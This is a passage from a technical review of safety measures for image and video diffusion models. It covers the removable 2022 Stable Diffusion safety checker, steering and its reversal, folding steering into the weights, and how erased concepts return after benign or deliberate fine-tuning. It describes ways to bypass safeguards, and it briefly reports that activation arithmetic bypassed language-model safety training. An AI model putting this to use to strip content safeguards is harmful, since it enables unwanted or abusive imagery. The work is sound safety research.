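Users of a hosted service can't switch steering off, because the operator chooses the sampler and sets the steering strength. Steering is still separate from the weights, and zero strength would still give ordinary sampling. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between hosted and downloaded models. Its attacker on a hosted service can only send prompts and look at the results, while its attacker with a downloaded checkpoint can remove added modules or query the bare model. If a hosted model can also be downloaded, as FLUX.2 [dev] can, a user who dislikes the host's steering can run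 the model without it, given a suitable computer.

### The safety checker of 2022

Users could also switch off an earlier safeguard, the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion. Stability AI released the model to the public on 22 August 2022, whereas its best-known rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, was available only through OpenAI's own service. A week later, Willison (2022) described this crucial difference in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, writing that Stability AI had "released the whole thing".

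Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the checker as part of the software by default, with settings that people could readily adjust. Its stated purpose is to remove images that "may not be desired by the model user". This suggests that the checker was meant more to spare users unwelcome images than to stop people who wanted them.

In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the source code what the checker did. Once the model had finished a picture, CLIP turned it into an embedding, and the checker compared this with 17 stored embeddings of unwanted concepts. If the cosine similarity to any of them exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black image. Three more embeddings, all for depictions of children, made the other thresholds stricter when a picture came close to one of them. All 17 concepts were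 sexual, so the checker didn't block violence or gore.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images, but it blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden or "a man". Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, a blog post from November 2022, describes getting a black box instead of dolphins. Such errors gave even people with innocent requests a reason to remove the checker. Schramowski and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because of its false alarms, but recommended it as an extra layer for sensitive applications such as those involving children.

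The developers added the checker only three days before the public release, according to Rando and colleagues. A tutorial on removing it, advertised in its title as taking five seconds, appeared before the end of August, when the checker had been in the software for at most about twelve days. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites the tutorial as evidence that the filter was easy to disable.

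Some users had no filter to remove. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew recount in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the weights leaked online a few days before the official release. Boykis writes that the model people downloaded to run locally had no filter, while the Diffusers version did. Rando and colleagues cite a change that added the checker, which was always a separate classifier, to the original code repository as well, so Boykis's description fits the weights better than it fits all the software around them.

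Casper and colleagues contrast this with DALL-E 2. OpenAI filtered prompts and images on its own systems and banned people who entered too many suspicious requests. They knew of no clear case in which anyone had obtained particularly offensive images from DALL-E 2, though part of their evidence was anecdotes from Reddit users who had tried and failed. OpenAI had also filtered the training data, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of controlling the software. Still, only Stable Diffusion's users could delete their model's image filter.

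Businesses that hold the weights can make the same choice. Lexica.art, a search site for Stable Diffusion prompts and images that had recently added its own generator, produced images that the safety checker withholds. Schramowski and colleagues tested the site and concluded that there seemed to be an interest in deactivating the checker. They could see only the results, so they couldn't tell whether the site had removed the checker, loosened it or never installed it. Visitors had no control over this, and the prompt "Japanese body" produced nudity even for people who might not have known that the model had this bias.

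### Why hiding the code doesn't help

The developers published the checker's 17 concepts only as embeddings, not as words. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. After publishing their paper, they learned that a plain list had already been available in a public repository belonging to LAION, the group that compiled Stable Diffusion's training data.

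The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the checker's words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. But this secrecy meant that people who built applications on the model couldn't easily tell that the checker ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a stronger filter. The researchers recommend that developers document their safeguards openly and publish the known failures.

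Keeping a safeguard's workings secret may hinder someone who has to get past it while it is running, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without steering and doesn't need to know how it works. Even if the developer scrambled the steering code, spread it over many modules or combined several methods, the network would still accept a latent and an encoded prompt and return a prediction. Software that won't run with steering disabled restricts only the people who use that software. To make the network itself behave differently, the developer would have to change the weights.

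Secrecy would also go against what Schramowski and colleagues wanted from SLD. They point out that an operator could use similar techniques for censorship, and they urge everyone who uses SLD to state which content it suppresses. They also let users change both the list of unwanted concepts and the strength, because a professional artist and a four-year-old child have different needs. Being able to switch steering off is therefore partly a feature, and it becomes a weakness only when a developer relies on steering to restrain someone who doesn't want to be restrained.

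### Reversing the direction

The strength setting can also, in principle, be negative. SLD's safety term is a direction in the space of predictions, and a sampler can add it as easily as subtract it. Schramowski and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the guidance to build a model that generates mainly inappropriate content.

Fixed activation vectors have the same symmetry, because changing the sign of a vector that points from unsafe activations to safe ones reverses its direction. Simple reversal is probably less useful against Conditioned Activation Transport, whose gate applies the push only to activations that already resemble the unsafe examples. With the gate in place, a reversed push would not affect most harmless requests.

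It is unclear how much reversal adds for someone who holds the weights, since they can already describe the unwanted concept in the prompt. Reversed guidance relies on what the same network learned about the concept, so it has little to amplify if the network learned little. Reversal might matter more for prompts that don't mention the concept, since it could turn ordinary requests into unsafe images.

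Steering may be a bigger threat to models whose safety comes from training. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of language models, found that simple arithmetic on a model's internal values could bypass its safety training without retraining. It concludes that developers who release weights need to secure both the weights and access to activations, which is hard to do when people can run the model on their own machines. The result doesn't transfer directly to image generators, many of which haven't been trained to refuse requests.

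Weight edits can also be misused. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which proposes one, warns that someone could use it to replace safe concepts with unsafe ones. But that requires producing a new checkpoint, whereas a steering direction can change from one image to the next. Some researchers want steering to be this easy to adjust. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026), for instance, describes a single number, set while the model runs, that smoothly adjusts a frozen generator's trade-off between content and style. Whoever runs the sampler can adjust steering just as easily, whatever they want to produce.

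### How researchers treat the problem

Gandikota and colleagues developed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains the network itself to avoid a concept, so the sampler doesn't have to steer away from it. One of their main arguments for editing the weights was that people with access to them can easily get round guidance and filters, whereas the edit "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They therefore considered the edited weights safe to distribute.

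This claim, from the abstract, is stronger than the wording elsewhere in the paper, which describes the edit as "difficult to circumvent". It is also stronger than the main nudity test supports. On 4,703 prompts, the number of images in which a detector found exposed body parts fell from 796 with the original model to 134 with the edited one. The test measures what the edited model generates from prompts, not what someone could do by changing its weights, so it can't establish that the removal is permanent. The edit also protects only the edited copy, and the original Stable Diffusion weights were already public.

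The switch-off argument does support the more modest claim that editing the weights removes the easiest way to bypass the safeguard, because setting the steering strength to zero then has no effect. It does not establish whether the remaining ways are hard enough to make the safeguard effective.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) are more measured in *Six-CD*, writing that inference-time methods run a risk of "being disabled in open-sourced models". They make the same objection to detectors that inspect finished images. The *Six-CD* benchmark compares negative prompts and SLD with weight edits such as ESD by how often each removes an unwanted concept. It measures each method while it is in use, so two methods with the same score could offer very different protection after release.

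In October 2026, Xiahou and colleagues were still making this objection, calling inference-time steering fragile partly because of its "bypassability in open-source settings". Their method uses sparse autoencoders to work out a correction and then trains it into the weights, so an attacker would have to alter the weights instead of just removing a module. But they specify that the model's provider isn't responsible for what happens after someone modifies the weights. They therefore count removal as a failure of steering while mostly setting aside the corresponding attack on their own method. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, although altering the weights does take more effort than removing a module.

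*OPSD-Erase*, published in November 2026, also favours defences in the weights. It argues that, after release, erasure depends on how the released sampler behaves during generation, because small errors at each step can add up over the whole run. Its training method therefore follows the path that the model itself takes when it makes an image. However, the person with the weights may use a different sampler. Unlike steering, a weight edit would still be present, but it might work less well along a path that the training did not cover.

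Papers that propose steering tend to present unchanged weights as an advantage. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that editing a model may damage abilities unrelated to the unwanted concept, and that steering avoids this. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes steering methods as plug-and-play safeguards that preserve the base model. These are good reasons for an operator to choose steering, but because the weights are unchanged, anyone who holds them can run the model without it.

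*Decoupled Safety Control* also shows how easy it is to overlook who controls a safeguard. Its introduction cites unsafe output from open-source models as a reason for better safeguards, then offers an improvement that works only if someone runs it, without specifying who would. The omission does no harm for a hosted service, where the provider obviously runs the safeguard, but whether a downloaded model has it at all depends on the person running the model.

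A paper can state what access it assumes an adversary has in a sentence or two. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of safety in fast image generators, says that it mainly considers an adversary who controls only the prompts, in line with earlier work, and that some of its tests give the adversary access to the full weights. When a steering paper reports an attack success rate for a prompt-only adversary, the rate applies to a hosted service that keeps steering on, and to a local pipeline only while its owner leaves steering on.

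## Can steering be written into the weights before release?

A developer who wants steering to last after release can try to make it part of the checkpoint. For some methods this takes only a little algebra, because the steering operations have the same form as the arithmetic in the linear layers that make up much of the network.

### Adding a vector

A linear layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b, called the bias. If the sampler then adds a steering vector v with strength m, the output becomes

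W·h + b + m·v

*Why Steering Works* (2026), a paper on language models, treats the steering term m·v as a change to a layer's bias b. The developer can store b + m·v in the checkpoint instead of b, and the layer will give the steered output under any sampler. For example, if a bias entry is 0.2 and steering adds −0.5, the stored entry becomes −0.3.

The match is exact only if steering adds the same vector every time, since a bias doesn't change between sampling steps or between parts of the image. Some layers also have no bias. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) notes that a weight matrix can't absorb a constant offset. A matrix always maps zero to zero, but the steered layer would return m·v for that input. The developer would have to add a bias to such a layer, and the software that loads the model would have to use it.

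### Removing a direction

Projections fit into a weight matrix more easily. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters the main network through its cross-attention layers. Each layer has a matrix that turns a token's embedding into a key, which determines how strongly the token influences each part of the image. Another matrix turns the embedding into a value, the information the token contributes.

Suppose the sampler removes an unwanted direction from each embedding e, and P is the projection onto that direction. Each matrix W then receives (I − P)·e instead of e. But

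W·[(I − P)·e] = [W·(I − P)]·e

so the developer can multiply W by I − P once, store the result and leave the embeddings alone. To match the steering exactly, the developer has to do this for every key and value matrix. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, and therefore 32 such matrices.

As a small example, take W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]], written row by row, and the unwanted direction (1, 0). Then I − P is [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and

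W·(I − P) = [[0, 1], [0, 3]]

The original matrix turned the input (1, 0), which is the unwanted direction, into (2, 0), and the new one turns it into zero. The input (1, 1), which mixes the unwanted direction with a harmless one, gave (3, 3) and now gives (1, 3), the output of the harmless part alone. The sampler has no strength setting that would restore the unwanted part.

Nobody can calculate the original column from the new matrix alone, because infinitely many originals would produce the same matrix. For example, multiplying by I − P would have given the same result if the first column of W had been (5, −4) instead of (2, 0). However, other parts of the model may still represent the concept, and further training can change the column again.

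The column disappears only at full strength. To weaken a behaviour rather than remove it, Glass and colleagues multiply the projection by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the first column in the example would shrink to (1, 0), so the matrix would still respond to the unwanted direction.

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) puts a projection on the other side of the matrix, multiplying the final matrix of a cross-attention block from the left by I − ssᵀ, where s is a steering vector of length 1. In the example, s = (1, 0) would give [[0, 0], [0, 3]], and the layer could no longer produce any output in the unwanted direction. The paper describes this for two newer models, SDXL and SANA. For these, it takes one vector per layer from a faster version of the model and uses it at every step.

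Their main nudity test didn't use that folded version. It used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a different vector for each sampling step, which a single stored matrix can't reproduce. It also used a strength of 2, which reverses the unwanted component instead of removing it.

### Choosing what to remove

A real concept takes up more than one direction and overlaps with concepts the developer wants to keep. *CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) gives the example of "nude anime", which belongs to both nudity and anime. The method finds the main directions in the embeddings of phrases to remove and phrases to keep, then edits the key and value matrices to suppress what belongs only to the unwanted set. The calculation takes about two seconds. The method is a softer version of the plain projection above because it gives more weight to the more important directions.

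Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, take the directions from activations recorded during image generation instead of from the encoded text. Classifiers that used these activations recognised about five times as many new prompts for the unwanted concept as classifiers that used text embeddings. Their method, CASE, multiplies the key and value matrices by

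E = I − P_F·(I − P_R)

where P_F projects onto the directions to forget and P_R onto those to retain. Anything in the retained subspace passes through unchanged.

This protection weakens the erasure when the direction to forget overlaps with the one to retain. If the direction to forget is (1, 0) and the one to retain is (0.6, 0.8), then E is [[0.36, 0.48], [0, 1]]. This matrix leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged but shrinks (1, 0) to (0.36, 0), so over a third of the unwanted direction remains.

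For nudity, Moon and colleagues specified no concepts to retain. A detector found nudity in 37.7% of the original model's images, 1.6% of CASE's, 5.7% of SAFREE's and 26.3% of CURE's. CASE also stayed closer than SAFREE to the original's general image quality. But its score for preserving related concepts fell from 0.609 to 0.402, below SAFREE's 0.491. A projection in the weights can therefore suppress a concept at least as well as steering that runs with each prompt, although here it damaged related concepts more.

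### The low-rank refusal vector

Steering Fields' lead author had earlier worked on a method that is written into the weights. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues, 2025) applied it to text-to-video models, which generate a series of frames in much the same way as image models generate a picture.

The method needs only five pairs of prompts, such as a description of a blonde woman with and without the word "naked". The refusal vector r is the average difference between their activations, unsafe minus safe. Because r also picks up unrelated features, the method compares the pairs with neutral prompts, such as ones about dogs or trees, to estimate 100 directions specific to the unwanted concept. It then keeps only the part of r that lies along those directions.

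This step is partly unclear from the published formulas. After the average is subtracted, five differences can span at most four independent directions, so the other 96 must come from the neutral prompts or from additional samples that the formulas omit.

If q is the cleaned vector scaled to length 1, the edit simplifies to

W_new = W·(I − λ·q·qᵀ)

The edit removes only one direction from the matrix, even though the search for a good direction is "low-rank". Facchiano and colleagues set the strength λ to 1, as in the matrix example, and apply the vector at layers 17 and 18. Larger values of λ removed more unsafe content but visibly corrupted the videos.

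As judged by GPT-4o, the edit cut the average share of unsafe videos across the categories tested from 48.9% to 12.6% for Open-Sora, and from 68.1% to 9.9% for ZeroScope. The standard measure of video quality hardly changed with the edit. With SAFREE, 43.1% of ZeroScope's videos were still unsafe. The edit worked much better for gore, which fell from 74.9% to 5.3%, than for copyrighted characters and trademarks, where a third of the videos were still unsafe.

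Most of the improvement came from the basic vector. For pornography on Open-Sora, the vector alone reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 44.7% to 18.0%, and the full method reduced it to 13.4%.

Facchiano and colleagues call the removal permanent and recommend the method for open-weight models. The edit is stored in the checkpoint and doesn't depend on the sampler. But it changes only a small part of the network, and, as with ESD, tests with prompts can't show that the removal is permanent.

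### What doesn't fold in

An operation folds exactly into a linear layer if it amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector. The correction can still depend on the input, as when a projection removes more from an activation that contains more of the concept. *WAQS* (2026) extends this to steering directions that change with the activation, and shows that they too can fold into the weights if the overall operation keeps this form.

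Gated steering can't be written into a weight matrix. CASteer, for example, has a gated version that removes the unwanted component only when it is positive. If the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the gate turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and leaves (−1, −1) unchanged. But any matrix that turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) also turns (−1, −1) into (0, −1), so no matrix can reproduce the gate. Adding a bias doesn't help, because the gate leaves the zero vector unchanged and the bias would therefore have to be zero.

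CASteer's results give some idea of what a developer loses by dropping the gate. The detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 7 with gated steering and 12 with ungated steering. The difference was larger for hateful content, where 29.0% of images were inappropriate with the gate and 35.5% without it. Both versions still used separate vectors for each step, so the comparison shows only the effect of removing the gate.

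A gate isn't always accurate either. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of erasing the character Sonic while keeping Snoopy. At its default threshold, CASteer's gate wrongly opened for 65% of the Snoopy activations and missed 21% of the Sonic ones. RASteer makes the direction more specific and adjusts it at each layer and step, which improves the results but makes the method even harder to fold into the weights.

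A developer could multiply the fixed part of SAFREE, the projection away from the concept subspace, into the key and value matrices, but it would then act on every token at every step. SAFREE uses the prompt to choose which tokens and steps to change, and it projects the result onto a space that also depends on the prompt. Yoon and colleagues designed these prompt-dependent parts to protect harmless prompts, so writing only the fixed projection into the weights would lose much of what distinguishes the method.

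Conditioned Activation Transport has both a gate and a non-linear map, so it can't be folded into the weights either. Steering Fields recalculates its direction from complete predictions at every step, so only its special case with a constant vector would reduce to a bias term.

Developers can ship a gate or a learned map as an extra module, perhaps in the same file as the checkpoint. But anyone with the file can leave the module out, as they can with steering. A LoRA adapter, a small set of matrices that adjusts existing weights, is different because the developer can add its matrices to the weights and release only the combined weights.

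### Training the network to imitate steering

Safety guidance combines several complete predictions from the network, so it doesn't correspond to a change in any single matrix. A developer can instead train the network to produce the steered prediction directly, which is how ESD works.

Gandikota and colleagues start from the images they want the edited model to produce:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(u|x)^η

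Here P(x) is the original model's probability of producing image x, and P(u|x) is the probability that the image shows the unwanted concept u. Images that clearly show the concept become less likely, and η controls how much less.

Bayes' rule replaces P(u|x) with P(x|u)·P(u)/P(x). After taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x, P(u) drops out because it doesn't depend on the image:

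∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η·[∇log P(x|u) − ∇log P(x)]

For a noisy image, a diffusion model's noise predictions are estimates of these gradients, apart from a common factor. Replacing the gradients with predictions gives the target for training:

ε_target = ε_∅ − η·(ε_u − ε_∅)

This is guidance in the opposite direction. The edited network learns to make the prediction when it receives the unwanted concept as its prompt, by minimising

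‖ε_new(z_t, u) − ε_target‖²

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) also writes the objective as a squared error, but it omits u from the edited network's input, whereas Gandikota and colleagues' own rule includes it.

With the earlier values of 0.10 for the blank prediction and 0.40 for the unwanted concept, η = 1 gives a target of −0.20. Suppose training reaches this target and leaves the blank prediction unchanged. If a user then asks for the concept with an ordinary guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler calculates 0.10 + 7.5 × (−0.20 − 0.10) = −2.15, so the user's guidance pushes the image away from the concept. The original model would have given 2.35.

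Training needs only the concept's name, with no pictures. At each of 1,000 training steps, the edited network produces a partly denoised image, a frozen copy of the original network calculates a target from it, and the training program adjusts the edited network towards that target. The released checkpoint doesn't include the frozen copy.

Gandikota and colleagues train different layers depending on the concept they want to remove. Training only the cross-attention layers mainly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits removing an artist's style. To remove nudity, they train the other layers, because the model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

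Training steering into the weights can work better than applying it at inference time. In one study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by a particular artist. Imitations from the original model averaged 3.21. Two inference-time methods, negative prompts and SLD, lowered the average to 2.22 and 2.00, while ESD, the trained version, lowered it to 1.12.

Newer models may need different edits. Facchiano and colleagues compared Steering Fields on FLUX.1 with ESD and Unified Concept Editing, a method that calculates new key and value matrices so that an unwanted phrase acts like a harmless one. On prompts meant to produce nudity, the detection rate was 70.7% for the original model, 41.9% with ESD and 72.3% with Unified Concept Editing, so the last had no clear effect. An edit designed for Stable Diffusion's fixed prompt embedding may not work in FLUX.1, where text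 and image share attention layers and the text's representation changes as it passes through them.

### A fixed strength for everyone

Once steering is part of the weights, the developer has to choose a strength before knowing what anyone will ask for. Gandikota and colleagues measured the consequences by erasing nudity at three strengths and then generating pictures of ten ordinary kinds of object:

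| Strength η | Nudity removed | Drop in object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from the lowest setting to the highest removed another nine percentage points of nudity but made the damage to unrelated objects almost five times as large. A hosted service could reserve strong steering for risky prompts, but the edited checkpoint applies the same edit to every prompt, even a request for a picture of a church.

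Erasing one object from a model can also make it worse at drawing others. When Gandikota and colleagues removed French horns, a classifier's accuracy on images of the nine remaining objects fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Removing churches was less successful, because the model often left out the crosses but still drew the building.

A developer could release several checkpoints with different steering strengths, but users who want the unwanted content would choose the weakest. Adding a concept later means releasing another checkpoint, and people with the old one may never replace it. Wu and colleagues cite this inflexibility as a reason to prefer inference-time steering, which an operator can switch on or off, or combine, without managing different sets of weights.

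### When the original is already public

Writing steering into the weights restricts only people who use the edited copy. If the original checkpoint is already public, anyone who wants the removed content can keep using the original, however thoroughly the developer edited the new one. In the matrix example, anyone could then read the lost column from the original file.

Much of the research uses models in this position. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues still ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone has been able to download since 2022. Such tests are a good way to compare methods, but releasing an edited version of that model wouldn't stop people from using the original. The edited version is still useful to a company that wants to remove a character from its own service after a complaint, or to someone who doesn't want to see nudity.

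To restrict people who do want the content, the developer has to edit the model before its first release and keep the original private. The developer has to do the same for any faster or smaller versions made from it, because users could switch to an unedited one. An edit made on release day would still come too late if the model had already leaked, as Stable Diffusion did.

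## Do weight edits and filtered training data survive release any better?

If a developer edits the weights before the first release, no sampler setting can turn the edit off. Gandikota and colleagues therefore considered their edited model safe to distribute. But many people who download a checkpoint fine-tune it, perhaps to teach it their own drawing style or what their dog looks like. This changes the weights again and can undo the edit even if nobody intends it to.

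### Concepts that return by accident

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven weight edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three of the same edits to Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then fine-tuned the edited models on harmless pictures, usually for 1,000 steps with a LoRA adapter, and prompted them for the removed concepts.

In the largest test, they removed 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. In the other tests, they removed Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), or four kinds of unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). The table shows the share of test images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which an automated judge detected the removed concept, before and after fine-tuning.

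| Edit | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| ScissorHands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
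| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The first five edits work by fine-tuning the network, and further fine-tuning largely reversed them in the celebrity test. The result for Unified Concept Editing, a closed-form edit, barely changed. MACE, which combines the two approaches, fell in between. The blank entry is for an edit that left the model unable to produce usable images.

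An edit can also look stable because it never worked. Unified Concept Editing left 64.9% of the images in the last column unsafe before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had little protection to remove. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same edit again kept the celebrities out, whereas with ESD their share rose from 29.1% to 92.9%.

A removed concept can return after much less training. Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to remove ten celebrities from a model. Training it for 1,000 steps on 50 pictures brought them back in 16% of images, and 20 steps on 250 pictures brought them back in 12%. Using more pictures or more steps raised these rates.

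Occasionally, a removed concept appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as an automobile when the prompt asked for an airplane. This happened on at most about 0.8% of 2,000 prompts for any edit, but it could surprise someone who had chosen an edited model to avoid the concept.

Suriyakumar and colleagues call the new pictures unrelated, though portraits of ten celebrities have a lot in common with portraits of 100 others. In the newer *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used pictures much further from the removed concept. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then taught the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. After 200 training steps, the share of prompts that produced exposed bodies had risen from 44% to 50% with ESD edits, from 28% to 54% with Unified Concept Editing, and from 2% to 30% with Co-Erasing.

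Unified Concept Editing did much worse with nudity than with celebrities. It changes how the network responds to particular words, which suits a person's name better than something so diffuse. The detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures, so these figures overstate how often the models drew actual nudity. The increases still suggest that the edits weakened.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared eleven edits on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after fine-tuning on harmless data. They scored robustness as

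R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δh))

where Δh is the change in a harmfulness score. R is 0.5 if fine-tuning changes nothing, and higher if the model becomes safer. When they retrained all the weights on ordinary captioned photographs, seven of the eleven edits scored above 0.5. The best were Unified Concept Editing, at 0.942, and a method that builds on it, at 0.980. The worst scored 0.149.

The paper describes a general collapse in safety, but under its formula, a score of 0.149 means that harmfulness rose by only 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Either the damage was small or the researchers calculated the scores differently from the published formula. The ranking is probably more useful than the scores.

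Accidental recovery can also happen on hosted services. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model online without seeing its weights. Such a company could weaken its own edit by training on a customer's harmless pictures, and many users don't know that this can happen.

### Why further training disturbs an edit

Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for a cause in a very simple diffusion model, which predicts noise with a single matrix W. Training minimises the average of ‖W·x_t − ε‖², where the noisy picture is

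x_t = √α·x₀ + √(1 − α)·ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε the noise, and α the share of the clean picture that remains. Suppose an edit has removed a direction v of length 1, so that vᵀW = 0. The gradient of the training loss along v, which determines how training changes the weights in that direction, is then

2·E[(vᵀW·x_t − vᵀε)·(vᵀx_t)] = −2√(1 − α)

where E stands for the average over pictures and noise. The term with W is zero because of the edit. The other term isn't, because the noisy picture contains the noise that the network has to predict. With α = 0.75, the gradient is −1, so training begins to change the edited weights at the very first step.

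The paper derives a lower bound on the gradient that depends on how much the new training directions overlap with the removed concept. But the exact expression for the gradient doesn't include this overlap, so in this simple model, training on any images, even unrelated ones, would disturb the edit.

The concept may still not come back. If the new pictures contain nothing along v, the network learns to treat everything in that direction as noise and remove it. The calculation helps explain why edits are fragile, but we need experiments to find out what the model draws afterwards.

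### Projected Gradient Unlearning

In April 2026, Aladawi, Alam and Karray proposed a way to strengthen existing edits against the same problem, which they call revival, in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on growing sets of other pictures, up to 500, and checked along the way whether the removed concept had returned. They counted it as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the images also matched the prompt well enough.

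In the version of ESD that leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, golf balls returned after training on only 50 pictures, while Van Gogh's style did not return until the sixth checkpoint. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that a style is spread over many parts of the network, so training has to restore more of them before the style reappears.

Their defence is an extra round of training before release. The developer chooses several concepts to retain that look like the removed one. For golf balls, these include pearls, marbles and eggs. A program runs prompts for them through the edited model, records the inputs to each layer, and finds the main directions among those inputs. If P is the projection onto these directions, the program changes each proposed weight update G to

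G_new = G·(I − P)

This is the same operation that removes an unwanted direction from an embedding, but here it acts on a weight update. If the retained direction is (1, 0), an update of (0.4, 0.3) becomes (0, 0.3). The layer's response to the input (1, 0) then does not change, but its response to other inputs can. For ESD, the developer continues the original erasure training in this way for 100 steps.

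The projection restricts only the developer's 100 steps, and anyone who fine-tunes the released model does so without it. It therefore doesn't guarantee that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, although the paper states that it does. The projection protects the retained concepts during hardening, but only tests can show whether the removed concept stays removed.

In the tests, the method worked better on one concept than on the other. Aladawi and colleagues compared it with Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence that simulates later fine-tuning and trains the model so that relearning a removed concept also damages related harmless ones. Each percentage is the highest share of images in which the classifier recognised the concept.

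| Removed from ESD's model | No hardening | Projected Gradient Unlearning | Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Returned at checkpoint 6 (71.4%) | No return (28.6%) | Returned at checkpoint 7 (35.2%) |
| Golf balls | Returned at checkpoint 1 (75.0%) | Returned at checkpoint 4 (40.0%) | No return (22.5%) |

The success with Van Gogh is narrow, since 28.6% is just below the threshold. It also depends on γ, which sets how many directions the projection covers. The style did not return when γ was 0.5 or 0.7, but it returned at checkpoint 8 when γ was 0.3 or 0.9. For golf balls, retaining other sports balls delayed the return only to checkpoint 2, and worked less well than retaining objects that merely look similar.

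Hardening can't fix an edit that has already failed. After Unified Concept Editing, golf balls still appeared in 80% of images, and hardening did not change that. It also didn't help with golf balls when ESD had changed only the cross-attention layers.

Its main advantage is that hardening takes only about six minutes and 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, whereas Meta-Unlearning needs about two hours and over 40 gigabytes. But the defence was tested on only two concepts and one model from 2022, which is limited evidence that it would work on the much newer models developers would apply it to.

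### Resisting deliberate retraining

All these tests used harmless pictures. An edit faces a harder test when someone chooses training data to bring the removed concept back. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) recovered concepts from all seven methods they tested, five weight edits and two kinds of steering. SLD was the hardest to circumvent while it was left on.

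Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, deliberately fine-tuned edited models on 200 captioned sexual images to measure how quickly the edits fail. ESD's protection failed after one or two training iterations, and SafeGen, another edit, failed within about ten. They measured how closely the generated images matched unsafe prompts. Because this measure covers everything in the prompt, including the setting and lighting, it may exaggerate how suddenly the unsafe content returned.

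Their own defence, Patronus, changes both the decoder and the main network. They train the decoder to turn unsafe latents into blank pictures. During training, they also fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on unsafe images, as an attacker would, then measure how far the unsafe content has returned and adjust the real model so that the same attack would fail. They repeat this with different training settings, because the developer can't know which ones an attacker will choose.

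Patronus resisted attackers with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 iterations. Beyond that, it occasionally produced unsafe images. Li, Pang and colleagues say that defeating it takes ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation as defeating earlier edits, and that harmless pictures lose almost no quality. They concede that no defence could stop someone with unlimited data and computing power, who could always train a new model from scratch.

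A defence of this kind can easily damage the rest of the model. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, found that IMMA, an earlier method, made attempts to relearn a style produce pure noise but also harmed unrelated, safe concepts. GIFT alternates between two kinds of training to avoid this. On safe images, the network learns to predict noise as usual. On unsafe ones, it minimises

−‖ε_θ − ε‖² + β·L_noise

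where ε_θ is the network's prediction and ε the true noise. The minus sign rewards bad predictions. The second term, weighted by β, pushes the network's internal values towards random numbers with the same mean and spread. Without it, the network might give bad predictions while keeping most of what it knows about the concept, which would make relearning easy.

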